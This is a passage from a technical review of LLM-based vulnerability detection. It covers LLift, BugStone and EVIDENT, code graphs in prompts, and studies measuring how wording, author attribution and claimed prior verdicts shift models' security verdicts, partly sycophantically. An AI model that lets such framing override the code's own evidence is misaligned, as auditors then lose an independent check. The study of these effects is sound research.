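The text of `fan_speed` is the same throughout each column, but the correct verdict changes, so a model that sees only the caller is partly guessing. Suppose 70% of helpers with this sort of name and declaration can return without storing anything. The model's best policy on the original is then to answer "yes" every time, which will be right 70% of the time. Seeing the helper can improve on that, but reading the caller more carefully can't.

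### How often one function is not enough

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) studied functions from the most widely used test sets and concluded that, for more than 90% of them, nobody could decide from the function alone whether it made the program vulnerable. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they collected on machine learning for vulnerability detection, all from leading conferences and journals, defined the task as making that decision from the function alone.

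One example comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. A function there divides by its parameter `num_splits`, so it crashes if the parameter is zero. Whether that can happen depends on the callers, which might all check the value first. The same problem affects functions that a test set labels safe, since many of them would be faulty if a caller passed a bad value.

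Detectors score well on these functions, which is surprising if the functions lack the necessary information. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, and it did about as well as the leading detectors. So a detector can score well on these datasets using word counts alone.

How far the argument applies depends on the question being asked. Risse and colleagues ask whether a function makes the whole program vulnerable, and by context they mostly mean the calling code. The earlier sample prompt avoids depending on that code by including the words "for some value of the argument". With that wording, the correct answer for the TensorFlow function is "yes" if nothing inside it rejects zero. Static analysis researchers call such a bug latent because it depends on what callers do, while a manifest bug requires no assumptions about them.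 An auditor may well want to know about both kinds.

With this wording, though, a correct "yes" counts as a false positive if the test set labels a function safe because no caller triggers its latent bug. The wording also doesn't show what the called functions do, so a reader can't tell what `read_sensor` stores, whatever the value of `channel`.

The missing code may also be far away. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 6,946 fixed Linux kernel bugs reported by Google's automatic fuzzer, syzbot. In 10.3% of cases the fix was outside the directory where the crash occurred, and in 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. The bugs are of many kinds, and the crash site is only a rough guide to where a reviewer would start reading, but the figures suggest that neighbouring functions added to the prompt will sometimes not include the cause.

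The kernel flaw CVE-2024-41010 is a harder test of the argument, because rewording the question about arguments would not help. Zibaeirad and Vieira use it to show why their CWE-Trace samples include code from several files. The relevant lines, simplified, are these:

```c
/* tcx.h */
struct tcx_entry {
    bool miniq_active;                  /* the fix: u32 */
};

/* sch_ingress.c */
tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);      /* the fix: tcx_miniq_inc(entry) */
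```

The kernel must count an entry's users so that it frees the entry only after the last one has finished. A `bool` can record that there is a user but not how many. If two users set it to true and one of them then sets it to false, the kernel can free the entry while the other still needs it, which leads to a use-after-free. The code in `sch_ingress.c` that sets the flag looks correct on its own, and a reader has to open the header to see that the field is a `bool` and can't hold a count.

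This supports Risse and colleagues' point and extends it from callers to type definitions. The name `tcx_miniq_inc` in the patched version also suggests counting, so a model could classify the vulnerable/patched pair correctly from that name alone.

Missing code does not explain every failure, at least for the small models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested. Samples from 2024 or earlier in CWE-Trace average two functions and about 110 lines, and they include any type definitions and macros that the reviewers considered necessary. The models still scored close to 50%.

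### How LLift finds the missing helper

*Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes LLift, an early system for supplying code only when the model needs it. LLift uses a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to find uninitialised reads in the Linux kernel. It starts from the output of UBITect, a two-stage static analyser from 2020.

UBITect's first stage analyses the whole kernel and follows the order of statements, but it does not track which branch the program took. It produced about 140,000 candidates, nearly all of them false alarms. The second stage uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions for following each path. This is more precise but can take a very long time, so UBITect limits each candidate to ten minutes and two gigabytes of memory. About 40% of the candidates, roughly 53,000, exceeded a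 limit and were discarded, along with any real bugs among them.

One kernel function that parses internet addresses calls `sscanf` to read four numbers from a string such as `192.168.0.1`, and uses them only if `sscanf` returns at least 4. This check guarantees that all four are set, because `sscanf` returns the number of items it stored. UBITect's first stage doesn't account for the check, so it flags the numbers as possibly unset. Its second stage then tries to follow the loops inside `sscanf` over a string of unknown length, and runs out of time or memory.

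LLift hands such a candidate to the model in three steps.

1. Find the initialiser, here `sscanf`.
2. Extract the conditions that must hold after the call for the program to reach the use of the variable. Li and colleagues call these the post-constraint. Here it is a return value of at least 4.
3. Summarise what the initialiser stores when the post-constraint holds.

The variable counts as "must initialise" if the initialiser stores a value on every path compatible with the post-constraint, and otherwise as "may initialise". LLift reports a bug only for "may initialise". In symbols, with *C* for the post-constraint and *v* for the variable, it reports a bug if

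there is a path *p* through the initialiser such that *p* is compatible with *C* and *p* does not store *v*.

This rule gives the right answer on both versions of `fan_speed` with helper A. The original doesn't check the helper's return value, so both of the helper's paths count, and LLift should report the original because the path that returns −1 stores nothing. The patched version reaches the comparison only if the helper returned 0. That rules out the −1 path, and the remaining path always stores a reading. With helper C, a path that returns 0 without storing anything passes the check, so LLift would report the patched version too.

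Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 usually overlooked return-value checks unless the prompt explained them with examples, so they gave it examples of the common patterns and split the work into two conversations. The first covers the initialiser and its post-constraint, and the second covers what the initialiser does.

The prompts also tell the model that it can request any function whose code it lacks. A script detects these requests in the model's replies, finds the functions in the kernel source and adds their code and comments to the conversation. This continues until the model makes no more requests or the script has no more code to supply, for instance because the call goes through a pointer whose target is unknown. After giving its main answer in each conversation, the model reviews it against a list of rules, one of which is to choose "may initialise" when in doubt. LLift runs each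 candidate several times and takes the majority result.

Letting the model request code matters most for unfamiliar helpers. Li and colleagues describe a bug in the kernel's code for 9P, a file-sharing protocol, that closely resembles the one in `fan_speed`. The caller passes `&ecode` to `p9pdu_readf` and then uses `ecode` without checking whether the call succeeded. Given only the function's name, GPT-4 guessed that a function for reading data would always store some, and answered "must initialise". When it could request the code, it did so, found a path that fails before storing anything, and changed its answer to "may initialise".

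### What each part of LLift contributed

Li and colleagues tested the parts on 40 candidates, 13 of them real bugs and 27 false alarms. The baseline was a plain prompt to check the code for such bugs. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts, and the last column is recall minus the false-positive rate.

| Version | Bugs found (of 13) | False alarms flagged (of 27) | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
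|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2 | 15 | 15% | 56% | −40 points |
| Post-constraints | 5 | 14 | 38% | 52% | −13 |
| Post-constraints, code on request | 6 | 22 | 46% | 81% | −35 |
| The same, with self-check | 11 | 22 | 85% | 81% | +3 |
| The same, with split task but no self-check | 6 | 5 | 46% | 19% | +28 |
| All parts | 13 | 2 | 100% | 7% | +93 |

Showing the model more code did not help by itself. When Li and colleagues gave the model post-constraints and also let it request code, it found one more bug but raised eight more false alarms than with post-constraints alone. Judging by their logs, this happened because the model tended to lose track of the post-constraint when the task wasn't split and the model didn't check its own answer. It found a path in the helper that stored nothing and reported a bug, even though the caller's check ruled that path out.

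Splitting the task cut the number of false alarms flagged from 22 to 5, but the model found no more bugs. With the self-check on its own, the model found five more bugs and flagged no more false alarms, but the false-positive rate was still 81%. Only the combination did well at both finding bugs and avoiding false alarms.

The size of the final improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The 13 bugs were the ones that the complete LLift had already found in a larger run, so it was almost certain to do well on them. The test could not include bugs that only the simpler versions could find. With only 13 bugs, a single verdict also changes recall by almost eight percentage points. The test did not isolate the effect of repeated voting either. However, only 17 of the complete version's 25 correct clearances came out the same way in both of its first two runs, which suggests that voting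 was useful.

### Twenty-six reports and thirteen bugs

Li and colleagues applied LLift to 1,000 of the undecided candidates, from a version of Linux released in 2017. LLift reported 26 of them, and manual inspection confirmed 13 as real bugs, a precision of 50%. By comparison, only five of the 300 candidates that the team checked in full were real bugs, or fewer than 2%. LLift flagged ten of those 300, including all five bugs.

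Its recall of 100% was therefore measured on five bugs, plus 52 older ones that UBITect had already found. The older bugs were easier because none had a check after the call that the model had to interpret. Each candidate used about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost $0.43, so running all 53,000 would have cost around $23,000 at 2023 prices.

The 13 mistakes were all cases in which the variable was always set and the model said it might not be.

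| Cause of the false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| UBITect's report lacked detail, such as which field of a structure the program used | 5 |
| The model missed part of the post-constraint | 4 |
| The answer depended on information available only when the program runs | 4 |

So in at least five cases the model had incomplete information, and better reasoning would not necessarily have helped. A further test on EDK II, a code base for computer firmware, produced a similar error. A helper there fills the first four elements of an array inside a structure. As with CVE-2024-41010, the model lacked a type definition. It answered "may initialise" without the structure's definition, which would have shown whether the array had more than four elements.

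It is also unclear how much the 13 true reports mattered. The preprint of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) says that the Linux community had confirmed all 13. The published version reports only four confirmations and adds that maintainers considered the rest theoretical bugs, because triggering them requires a hardware error. Many of the helpers involved read hardware registers and have names like `read_reg` and `regmap_read`. The same objection would apply to `fan_speed` if `read_sensor` could fail only when the sensor was broken. The code would still contain an uninitialised read, but a busy maintainer might reasonably leave it alone.

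### One sentence in place of the helper's code

LLift's model has to work out what a helper does separately for each candidate. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, a system that does this once per helper. BugStone starts from a patch that fixed one misuse of a function, and a model condenses the patch into a rule for using the function correctly. A simple analyser then lists every other call to the function, and a model judges whether each caller breaks the rule.

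For `read_sensor` with helper A, the rule could go into the prompt as a comment on the declaration:

```text
/* Returns 0 if it stored a reading in *value. On any other
   return value it may have stored nothing, so callers must
   check the result before using the reading. */
int read_sensor(int channel, int *value);
```

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from the kernel. In one condition the prompt contained only the function, and the model had to classify it as buggy or not. In another the prompt also included the rule. The false-positive rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall, given that half of the functions were buggy.

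| Model | Recall, code only | Recall, with rule | False-positive rate, code only | False-positive rate, with rule | Pairs right, code only | Pairs right, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 85% | 66% | 18% | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 86% | 72% | 7% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82% | 89% | 59% | 8% | 29% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 85% | 93% | 54% | 10% | 37% | 83% |

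All four models date from 2025 or earlier. With the rule, recall rose a little and the false-positive rate fell by 44 to 65 points, which shows that the models could tell the versions apart and had not just shifted their response bias.

But the comparison overstates how much information about the helper contributes. The rule also specifies which mistake to look for, whereas the code-only prompt was a general question about bugs. The rule also comes from a fix for the same mistake elsewhere. Without such a fix, someone has to read the helper's code and write the rule, and a wrong rule will produce wrong verdicts. If `read_sensor` were helper C, the comment above would be false and would make the model more likely to find no bug in the patched `fan_speed`.

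Across the whole kernel, BugStone applied 135 rules to nearly 149,000 pieces of code and flagged 22,568 of them. Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 and found 246 genuine violations, or about 62%. Some violations were harmless because of code the model had not seen. In one case, a function failed to free memory after an error, but its callers freed it.

One of the rules concerns an uninitialised read much like the one in `fan_speed`. Under this rule, callers of the graphics function `core_link_read_dpcd` should set its output variable to zero first, because the function may leave it unset if it fails. None of the 770 pairs is an example of this rule, so Wu and colleagues have no separate score for it.

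Other systems go further and have the model write an analyser. *TyPatch* (2026) describes one, KNighter, in which a model summarises the mistake behind a kernel patch and then writes a complete checker for that mistake. An ordinary program, rather than the model, can then examine each function.

### Letting an analyser give the verdict

After LLift, some of its creators gave the model a smaller part in the decision. BugLens, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025), still had a model follow a structured procedure to sort real bugs from false alarms in an analyser's output. Its successor, EVIDENT, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses the model only to gather context. The model writes a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the relevant part of a driver, and a conventional analyser then determines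 whether the reported error can occur in the harness.

They illustrate the need for this with a bug in an Android sound driver that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed. The driver rejects a number greater than 16, copies it into a variable `n`, and uses a loop to write to elements 1 to `n` − 1 of a 16-element array. The check is insufficient because a header elsewhere declares the number as a 64-bit integer, and `n` has only 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) is negative, so it passes the check, and the conversion to 32 bits turns it into 17. The loop then writes past the end of the array.

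A model could make the same mistake when writing the harness, for example by limiting the input to the range 0 to 16. EVIDENT therefore makes the relevant numeric inputs cover the full range of their types and checks that the harness still includes the steps in the original warning. If a harness fails these checks, the warning stays on the list.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5 it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs, for an accuracy of 71%. Methods that relied on GPT-5.5's own verdict were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate because they removed more false alarms, but they also discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs. An auditor would probably prefer EVIDENT because it kept every bug. With a sample of only 40, however, its true miss rate could still be a few percent, and the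 checks on the harness do not prove that the harness preserves every path to the error.

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) applies a similar division of labour to uninitialised reads. A sanitizer first catches the bug in a running program, and a model then explains the cause. The explanation becomes a list of simple facts, such as which variable the program copied into which on a given line, and fixed logical rules determine whether those facts lead to the error. This checks whether the explanation is consistent but does not find new bugs, because the sanitizer has already detected the read.

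These results are better than those for functions judged alone, but they come from narrow tasks with a known kind of bug. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that, on whole projects, both specialised model-based detectors and conventional analysers tended to miss nearly everything or to produce an overwhelming number of false positives. The newer tests also don't report uninitialised reads separately. LLift does, but its figures are for a model from 2023.

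### Graphs of the function, and the cost of extra code

A prompt can also present the same function in a different form. *Representation Matters* (Stoltman, Tang and Cai, 2026) compared source code with three kinds of graph that static analysers use internally.

- A syntax tree shows how the parts of each statement fit together. For `fan_speed`, it shows that `temp > 70` compares a variable with a constant.
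- A control-flow graph shows the order in which statements can run. In the patched version it has a branch straight after the call to `read_sensor`, and in the original it does not.
- A program dependence graph shows which statements use values from which others, and which conditions control them. It would link the call that receives `&temp` to the comparison.

The model Qwen3.6-Plus received the graphs as text, with the relevant snippets of code in the labels. The test had 107 functions from PrimeVul, 55 of them vulnerable, and each prompt named the type of bug to look for. Accuracy here excludes the few replies without a usable verdict.

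| Content of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source code | 53.5% |
| Control flow | 68.0% |
| Dependence | 69.0% |
| Syntax tree | 72.1% |
| Control flow and dependence | 73.8% |
| Syntax tree and control flow | 80.4% |
| Syntax tree and dependence | 83.2% |
| Source code and dependence | 65.7% |
| Source code and syntax tree | 69.3% |
| Source code and all three graphs | 73.5% |

The model scored barely above 51% with source code alone, and answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored 51%. It did far better with a syntax tree and a dependence graph. Adding source code to a graph generally made the result worse. Graph-only prompts were also shorter, averaging about 6,000 tokens, against 10,800 for source code and 12,900 for both together.

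Stoltman and colleagues conclude that extra source code dilutes the useful evidence. In their example from FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, a function is safe because it checks the number of items against the available data before allocating memory. The model classified it as safe in all six prompts that contained only graphs, but flagged it in all three that combined graphs with source code. In those three, it attributed the supposed bug to a calculation in an unrelated function nearby. The prompts were well below the length limit, so truncation did not cause the errors.

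The same example shows that the graphs covered only the function under examination, while the source text also included other parts of the file. No prompt contained the source code of that function alone, so some of the graphs' advantage may come from leaving out irrelevant code. Prompt length may also have affected the results in other ways, because the test cut text from 44% of the source-only prompts for being too long, compared with 11% of the graph-only ones, and dropped solved examples from prompts that lacked room for them.

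The benefit also varied with the type of bug. For integer overflow, which accounted for more than half of the functions, graphs alone scored 78% and graphs with source scored 66%. For double free, graphs alone scored 65% and graphs with source scored 76%. None of the functions tested involved uninitialised reads, and each prompt ran only once on a single model. This evidence is too limited to justify replacing source code with graphs, but it is a good reason not to paste in a whole file.

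For `fan_speed`, a graph of the function would make the missing check easier to see but would not show what `read_sensor` stores. The body of `read_sensor` would show that, and in helper A it is only a few lines long. If those lines called other functions, someone would have to decide how far to follow the calls. *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025) describes several options, such as adding every called function down to a fixed depth, only those that contain security-sensitive calls, or only the three most similar to the function under examination. For an uninitialised read, a more direct approach is to follow the variable's address. Any function that receives `&temp` might store the missing value, while one that never receives it can usually be left out of the prompt, unless its result determines whether the store happens.

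## Wording the question

The question in the sample prompt for `fan_speed` was whether the function contains a use of an uninitialised variable. A reviewer could ask much the same question in other ways. The answers below assume helper A.

| Wording | Correct answer for the original | Correct answer for the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Is this function buggy? | Yes | Depends on what counts as a bug |
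| Is this function safe? | No | Depends on what counts as safe |
| Does this function contain an uninitialised read (CWE-457)? | Yes | No |
| Identify any uninitialised reads in this function. | One, at `temp > 70` | None |
| Verify that this function sets every variable before using it. | It does not | It does |

"Buggy" and "safe" don't specify what counts as a defect. The patched version runs the fan at full speed when a reading fails but never reports the failure, which a strict reviewer might object to. Asking "is it safe?" also reverses the answers, so "yes" means the function has no bug. A model that favours "yes" would raise false alarms when asked "is it buggy?" and miss bugs when asked "is it safe?".

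The last three wordings concern the same fact, although "identify" suggests there is a bug to find and "verify" suggests the code should pass. A careful human reviewer would reach the same verdict for all three, but language models often don't. This also happens outside code. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models answered inconsistently about the same fact depending on whether the question named the correct answer or a wrong one.

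### One sentence changed and the code held fixed

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of the question affects vulnerability verdicts. They gave eight models, five open and three commercial, 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and their 435 safe counterparts. They kept the code and the answer format the same and changed only the sentence or two before the code. The neutral version was "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable."

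Two variants put a statement about consequences before this request. One statement was about the benefits of correctly identifying safe code, which keeps development moving and avoids delays from false alarms. The other was about the risk of missing vulnerable code, which can lead to a damaging breach. Two more variants replaced the request with an instruction either to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. The ranges in the table come from the published rates for each model.

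| Wording | Average change in recall from neutral (points) | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for identifying safe code | −25.4 | −41.6 to −12.1 |
| Warning about missed bugs | −0.2 | −6.7 to +7.7 |
| "Verify that the code follows" guidelines | −3.5 | −15.4 to +10.3 |
| "Identify potential violations" of guidelines | +16.1 | +4.1 to +36.2 |

The praise lowered recall in every model. The warning made almost no difference on average, though it raised DeepSeek V3.1's recall by about eight points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by six. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a security review with the cost of a missed bug, so the warning adds little, while the praise gives them an unusual reason to judge code safe. This explanation fits the averages, but they did not test it.

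Asking the model to "verify" or "identify violations" changes the task, as the paper acknowledges, while the praise and the warning do not. A function can break a coding guideline without containing a vulnerability, so some of the extra "yes" verdicts on safe code may be defensible answers to the question as worded.

The other variants added a claim about the code's history. One pair attributed the code to either a newly hired junior developer or a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Another pair mentioned efficiency instead of security expertise, attributing the function to either a long-time contributor with a record of efficient code or a first-time contributor with a record of inefficient code. In the remaining variants, either an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, or the code had passed or failed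 pre-merge security checks.

The next table gives the results for the commercial models. Each cell shows the change in recall, then the change in false-positive rate, in percentage points, from the reassuring version to the alarming one.

| Change in the prompt | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for safe code → warning about missed bugs | +21.5 / +21.7 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +19.9 / +20.6 |
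| "Verify" → "identify violations" | +11.5 / +13.8 | +16.9 / +23.4 | +5.6 / +7.6 |
| Security engineer → junior developer | −4.4 / −5.8 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +3.8 / +3.4 |
| Long-time → first-time contributor | +1.1 / −3.5 | −0.4 / +0.5 | 0.0 / +0.2 |
| Marked SAFE → marked VULNERABLE | −9.3 / −10.9 | +28.1 / +32.4 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Passed checks → did not pass | −0.5 / −1.4 | +10.1 / +12.9 | +7.8 / +16.1 |

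Author names hardly affected these three models. They affected the open models far more, where recall averaged 18 points higher for the junior developer than for the security engineer, and 24 points higher for the first-time contributor than for the long-time one. The second gap is odd because those descriptions concerned speed and memory use, not security.

GPT 5.2, by contrast, flagged slightly more code when the author was the security engineer. Claude's average effect was small, but its verdicts changed in both directions. It answered "yes" for 12 vulnerable functions only with the junior developer's name, and for 15 only with the engineer's. The paper treats these as opposing effects that cancel out. However, random variation between runs could produce the same pattern, and neither of Claude's author effects was statistically significant.

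Among the commercial models, Claude was the most affected by being told an earlier verdict. When told that an analysis had found the code safe, it flagged about 61% of the vulnerable functions and 51% of the safe ones. When told that the analysis had found the code vulnerable, it flagged 89% and 84%. GPT 5.2 again moved in the unexpected direction, flagging less code when told that the code was vulnerable. Work on detecting code smells, which are signs of poor design such as overlong methods, shows similar instability. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) found that changing only the wording reversed 40 to 72% of two models' decisions, and that claiming the code had already passed static analysis almost eliminated detection.

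The effects are too consistent to be noise. Shahriar and colleagues measured 144 recall gaps, including some in tests on Java and Python, and 133 were statistically significant. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the average gap only from 19.7 to 18.5 points.

Switching from "verify" to "identify violations" raised recall by 24 points for use-after-free but by 12 for out-of-bounds writes. The paper's explanation is that a missing length check is easy to see, whereas finding a use-after-free requires following an object through the function, which leaves the verdict closer to the borderline. The paper gives no separate figure for uninitialised reads, but finding them also requires following a variable's state, so they are presumably also more sensitive to the wording.

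### A lower threshold or a better detector

Results on the safe functions show that "identify violations" was not an improvement, though it would look like one if the prompts were tested only on buggy functions. These are GPT 5.2's full results on the 435 pairs.

| Wording | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.1% | 86.0% | 51.1% |
| Praise for identifying safe code | 69.1% | 67.1% | 50.7% |
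| Warning about missed bugs | 90.5% | 88.7% | 50.4% |
| "Verify that the code follows" guidelines | 82.7% | 79.5% | 51.0% |
| "Identify potential violations" | 94.2% | 93.3% | 50.2% |
| Written by a security engineer | 94.0% | 90.3% | 51.0% |
| Written by a junior developer | 89.6% | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| Marked SAFE | 90.3% | 88.5% | 50.5% |
| Marked VULNERABLE | 81.1% | 77.7% | 51.0% |

Recall varies by 25 points, but it never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than about five. The pattern holds across all the models. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in false-positive rate against the change in recall for all 48 combinations of model and wording change. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.994, meaning that each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false-positive rate, on average.

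This also explains why precision hardly changes. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, precision is recall divided by the sum of recall and the false-positive rate. If the two rates are nearly equal, precision is close to one half, whether both are high or low. Across the study, precision mostly stayed between 0.49 and 0.55.

Signal detection theory distinguishes two ways a prompt could change a model's verdicts. Suppose the model assigns each function a level of suspicion and answers "yes" when that level exceeds a threshold. Buggy functions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. A prompt could lower the threshold, which produces more "yes" verdicts in both groups, or move the two groups' scores further apart, which makes the model better at distinguishing buggy functions from safe ones.

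If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in each group, both quantities can be calculated from the error rates:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z(p) converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between the groups, d′, is measured in standard deviations, and 0 means guessing. A lower threshold, c, means the model answers "yes" more readily.

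For GPT 5.2, the calculation with the praise is:

- d′ = z(0.691) − z(0.671) = 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06
- c = −½ × (0.50 + 0.44) = −0.47

With the warning it is:

- d′ = z(0.905) − z(0.887) = 1.31 − 1.21 = 0.10
- c = −½ × (1.31 + 1.21) = −1.26

The threshold moved by 0.79 standard deviations, and the distance between the groups (d′) moved by 0.04. With 435 functions in each group, chance can shift d′ by up to about 0.1, so there is no sign that either wording made GPT 5.2 better at recognising vulnerable code. A d′ of 0.10 is also very small. Given one buggy and one safe function, a detector with that d′ would rate the buggy one more suspicious about 53% of the time.

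Adding the right information to the prompt can have a very different effect. In Wu and colleagues' BugStone test, including the rule about the called function raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's d′, calculated with the same formula, from about 0.7 to 2.6.

The slope of 0.994 depends on how well the models detect bugs as well as on the wording. For a detector that is guessing, recall and the false-positive rate are always equal, so moving the threshold changes both by the same amount. For a good detector with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0, recall is 84% and the false-positive rate is 16%. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises recall by 14 points, to 98%, and the false-positive rate by 34 points, to 50%. You would therefore expect equal changes from models close to chance on this test. A stronger model might respond just as much to wording without showing a slope near 1.

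With the neutral prompt, Claude's recall was 73% and its false-positive rate was 63%. "Identify potential violations" raised both to about 92%, nearly eliminating the ten-point gap. For the three commercial models, no variant raised recall by more than it raised the false-positive rate, relative to neutral. Across all eight models, 14 of the 48 combinations of model and wording did, all of them with open models, and the gap between the two increases was mostly three points or less.

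### Whether a new "yes" found the bug

Some verdicts could still have changed because the model analyzed those functions better. To check, Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had called safe under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name, but vulnerable under the security engineer's name. GPT 5.2 identified the real bug in two, was partly right in another two, and was clearly wrong in five.

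One of the five was a function that assumes attribute names are unique and crashes if a model file contains duplicates. Under the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2 gave the explanation "Uses pointers to stable elements; logic safe". When the engineer's name was added to the prompt, the model reported a potential dangling pointer (a pointer to memory that is no longer valid). The code had no dangling pointer, and the model did not mention the duplicate names.

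Nine cases from one model are too few to give a reliable rate. Models also had to return only a short structured record, with the verdict before an explanation of at most ten words. The paper acknowledges that this limit may have constrained their reasoning. It also makes the explanations harder to judge, because ten words leave little room to describe an uninitialised read that depends on a helper's error path. The results apply most directly to quick verdicts, and a model that can work through the code first might be less sensitive to the wording.

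### Whether the context is fair evidence

A model that changes its verdict when the prompt includes the code's author or an earlier verdict may be using relevant evidence. Junior developers may well write more bugs than security engineers, and code that failed a security check probably deserves a closer look.

Shahriar and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, the false-positive rate rose almost as much as recall, and the models often justified their new verdicts with problems that did not exist. If the context had led the models to inspect the code more closely, the false-positive rate should not have risen, because they would have found nothing wrong in the safe functions. Second, when given a reassuring context, models frequently cleared vulnerable functions that they had flagged when the prompt mentioned no author or check, even though the context did not remove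 the bug.

These replies work well against the idea that context makes a model read more carefully. They are weaker against another version of the objection, in which context changes how likely a bug was in the first place. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to answer "yes" when

P(code | bug) / P(code | no bug) > [(1 − b) / b] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed bug]

where b is the probability of a bug before reading the code. The left side is the strength of the evidence in the code itself. Suppose that the two costs are equal and that a failed check raises b from 20% to 40%. The right side then falls from 4 to 1.5, and a sensible reviewer would flag code on weaker evidence. Recall and false alarms would both go up. The same reasoning covers the statement that false alarms cause delays, since it is a claim about costs, and a model that believed it should indeed flag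 less.

So a shifted threshold doesn't prove that a model reasoned badly. But other results are hard to explain this way. GPT 5.2 flagged code more often when it was attributed to a security engineer, while the open models flagged it less often, and these shifts can't both be correct responses to the attribution. GPT 5.2 also flagged less code after being told that an analysis had found it vulnerable. And the context in this test carried no information, because every function appeared with every label.

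Even if the shift is reasonable, it is a practical problem for an auditor. Suppose a static analyser reports `fan_speed` and the auditor wants a second opinion. If the prompt mentions the report, a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 becomes much more likely to agree, whether or not the report is right, so its agreement is no longer an independent check. Leaving the report out avoids this but also withholds any useful detail the analyser supplied.

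### Naming the kind of bug

Asking about a specific bug tells the model what to look for and defines what a "yes" means. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested this on their Linux kernel pairs. Besides asking whether code was vulnerable at all, they gave each model a hint such as "Check for CWE-416 Use After Free". The hint always named the type of bug in the vulnerable version. The table compares four of their eight models on flaws from 2024 or earlier.

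| Model | Recall, open question | Recall, bug named | Safe code cleared, open question | Safe code cleared, bug named | Accuracy, open question | Accuracy, bug named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 20.1% | 10.5% | 73.9% | 49.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 84.4% | 61.1% | 16.6% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 75.9% | 92.3% | 21.2% | 11.2% | 48.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% |

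When the question named the bug, Mistral went from flagging most code to clearing most of it, and its accuracy fell by about two points. CodeLlama moved in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1-mini leaned strongly towards "no" on both questions. Across all eight models and both periods, naming the bug lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points. None of these models scored much above chance on the open question, so the result may not hold for a more capable one.

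An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Khare, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), came to the more favourable conclusion that naming a specific weakness in the prompt reduced false alarms. The researchers asked 16 models of 2023 and 2024 either whether code was "prone to any security vulnerability" or whether it was prone to a named CWE. Part of their evidence came from 20 synthetic Java programs that GPT-4 had judged wrongly when asked the open question. It judged all 20 correctly when the weakness was named. However, choosing programs that GPT-4 got wrong with one prompt favours any other prompt in the comparison.

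In their wider results, the benefit of naming the weakness in the question depended on the code. On short C and C++ programs written to contain a known flaw, it raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy from 48% to 65% and its recall from 74% to 89%, so the model got better at telling flawed code from safe code. On functions from real projects, the same model's accuracy stayed at 52% and its recall fell from 53% to 32%. CodeLlama-7B's recall on the real functions rose from 2% to 85%, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

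The real functions came from CVEFixes, where Ding and colleagues found that only about half of the "vulnerable" labels were right. The wrong labels could hide some improvement. Longer code may also explain the result, since the model can't learn what an unseen helper does from the name of a weakness. BugStone's rule included that information, which may be why it helped so much more than a CWE number.

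An auditor looking for uninitialised reads still has good reason to name them in the prompt, so that a "yes" refers to that kind of bug. But these two studies don't support expecting the name alone to make the verdicts more accurate. Neither study tested a written definition with an explicit scope, such as "for some value of the argument" in the sample prompt.

### Wordings with the same meaning

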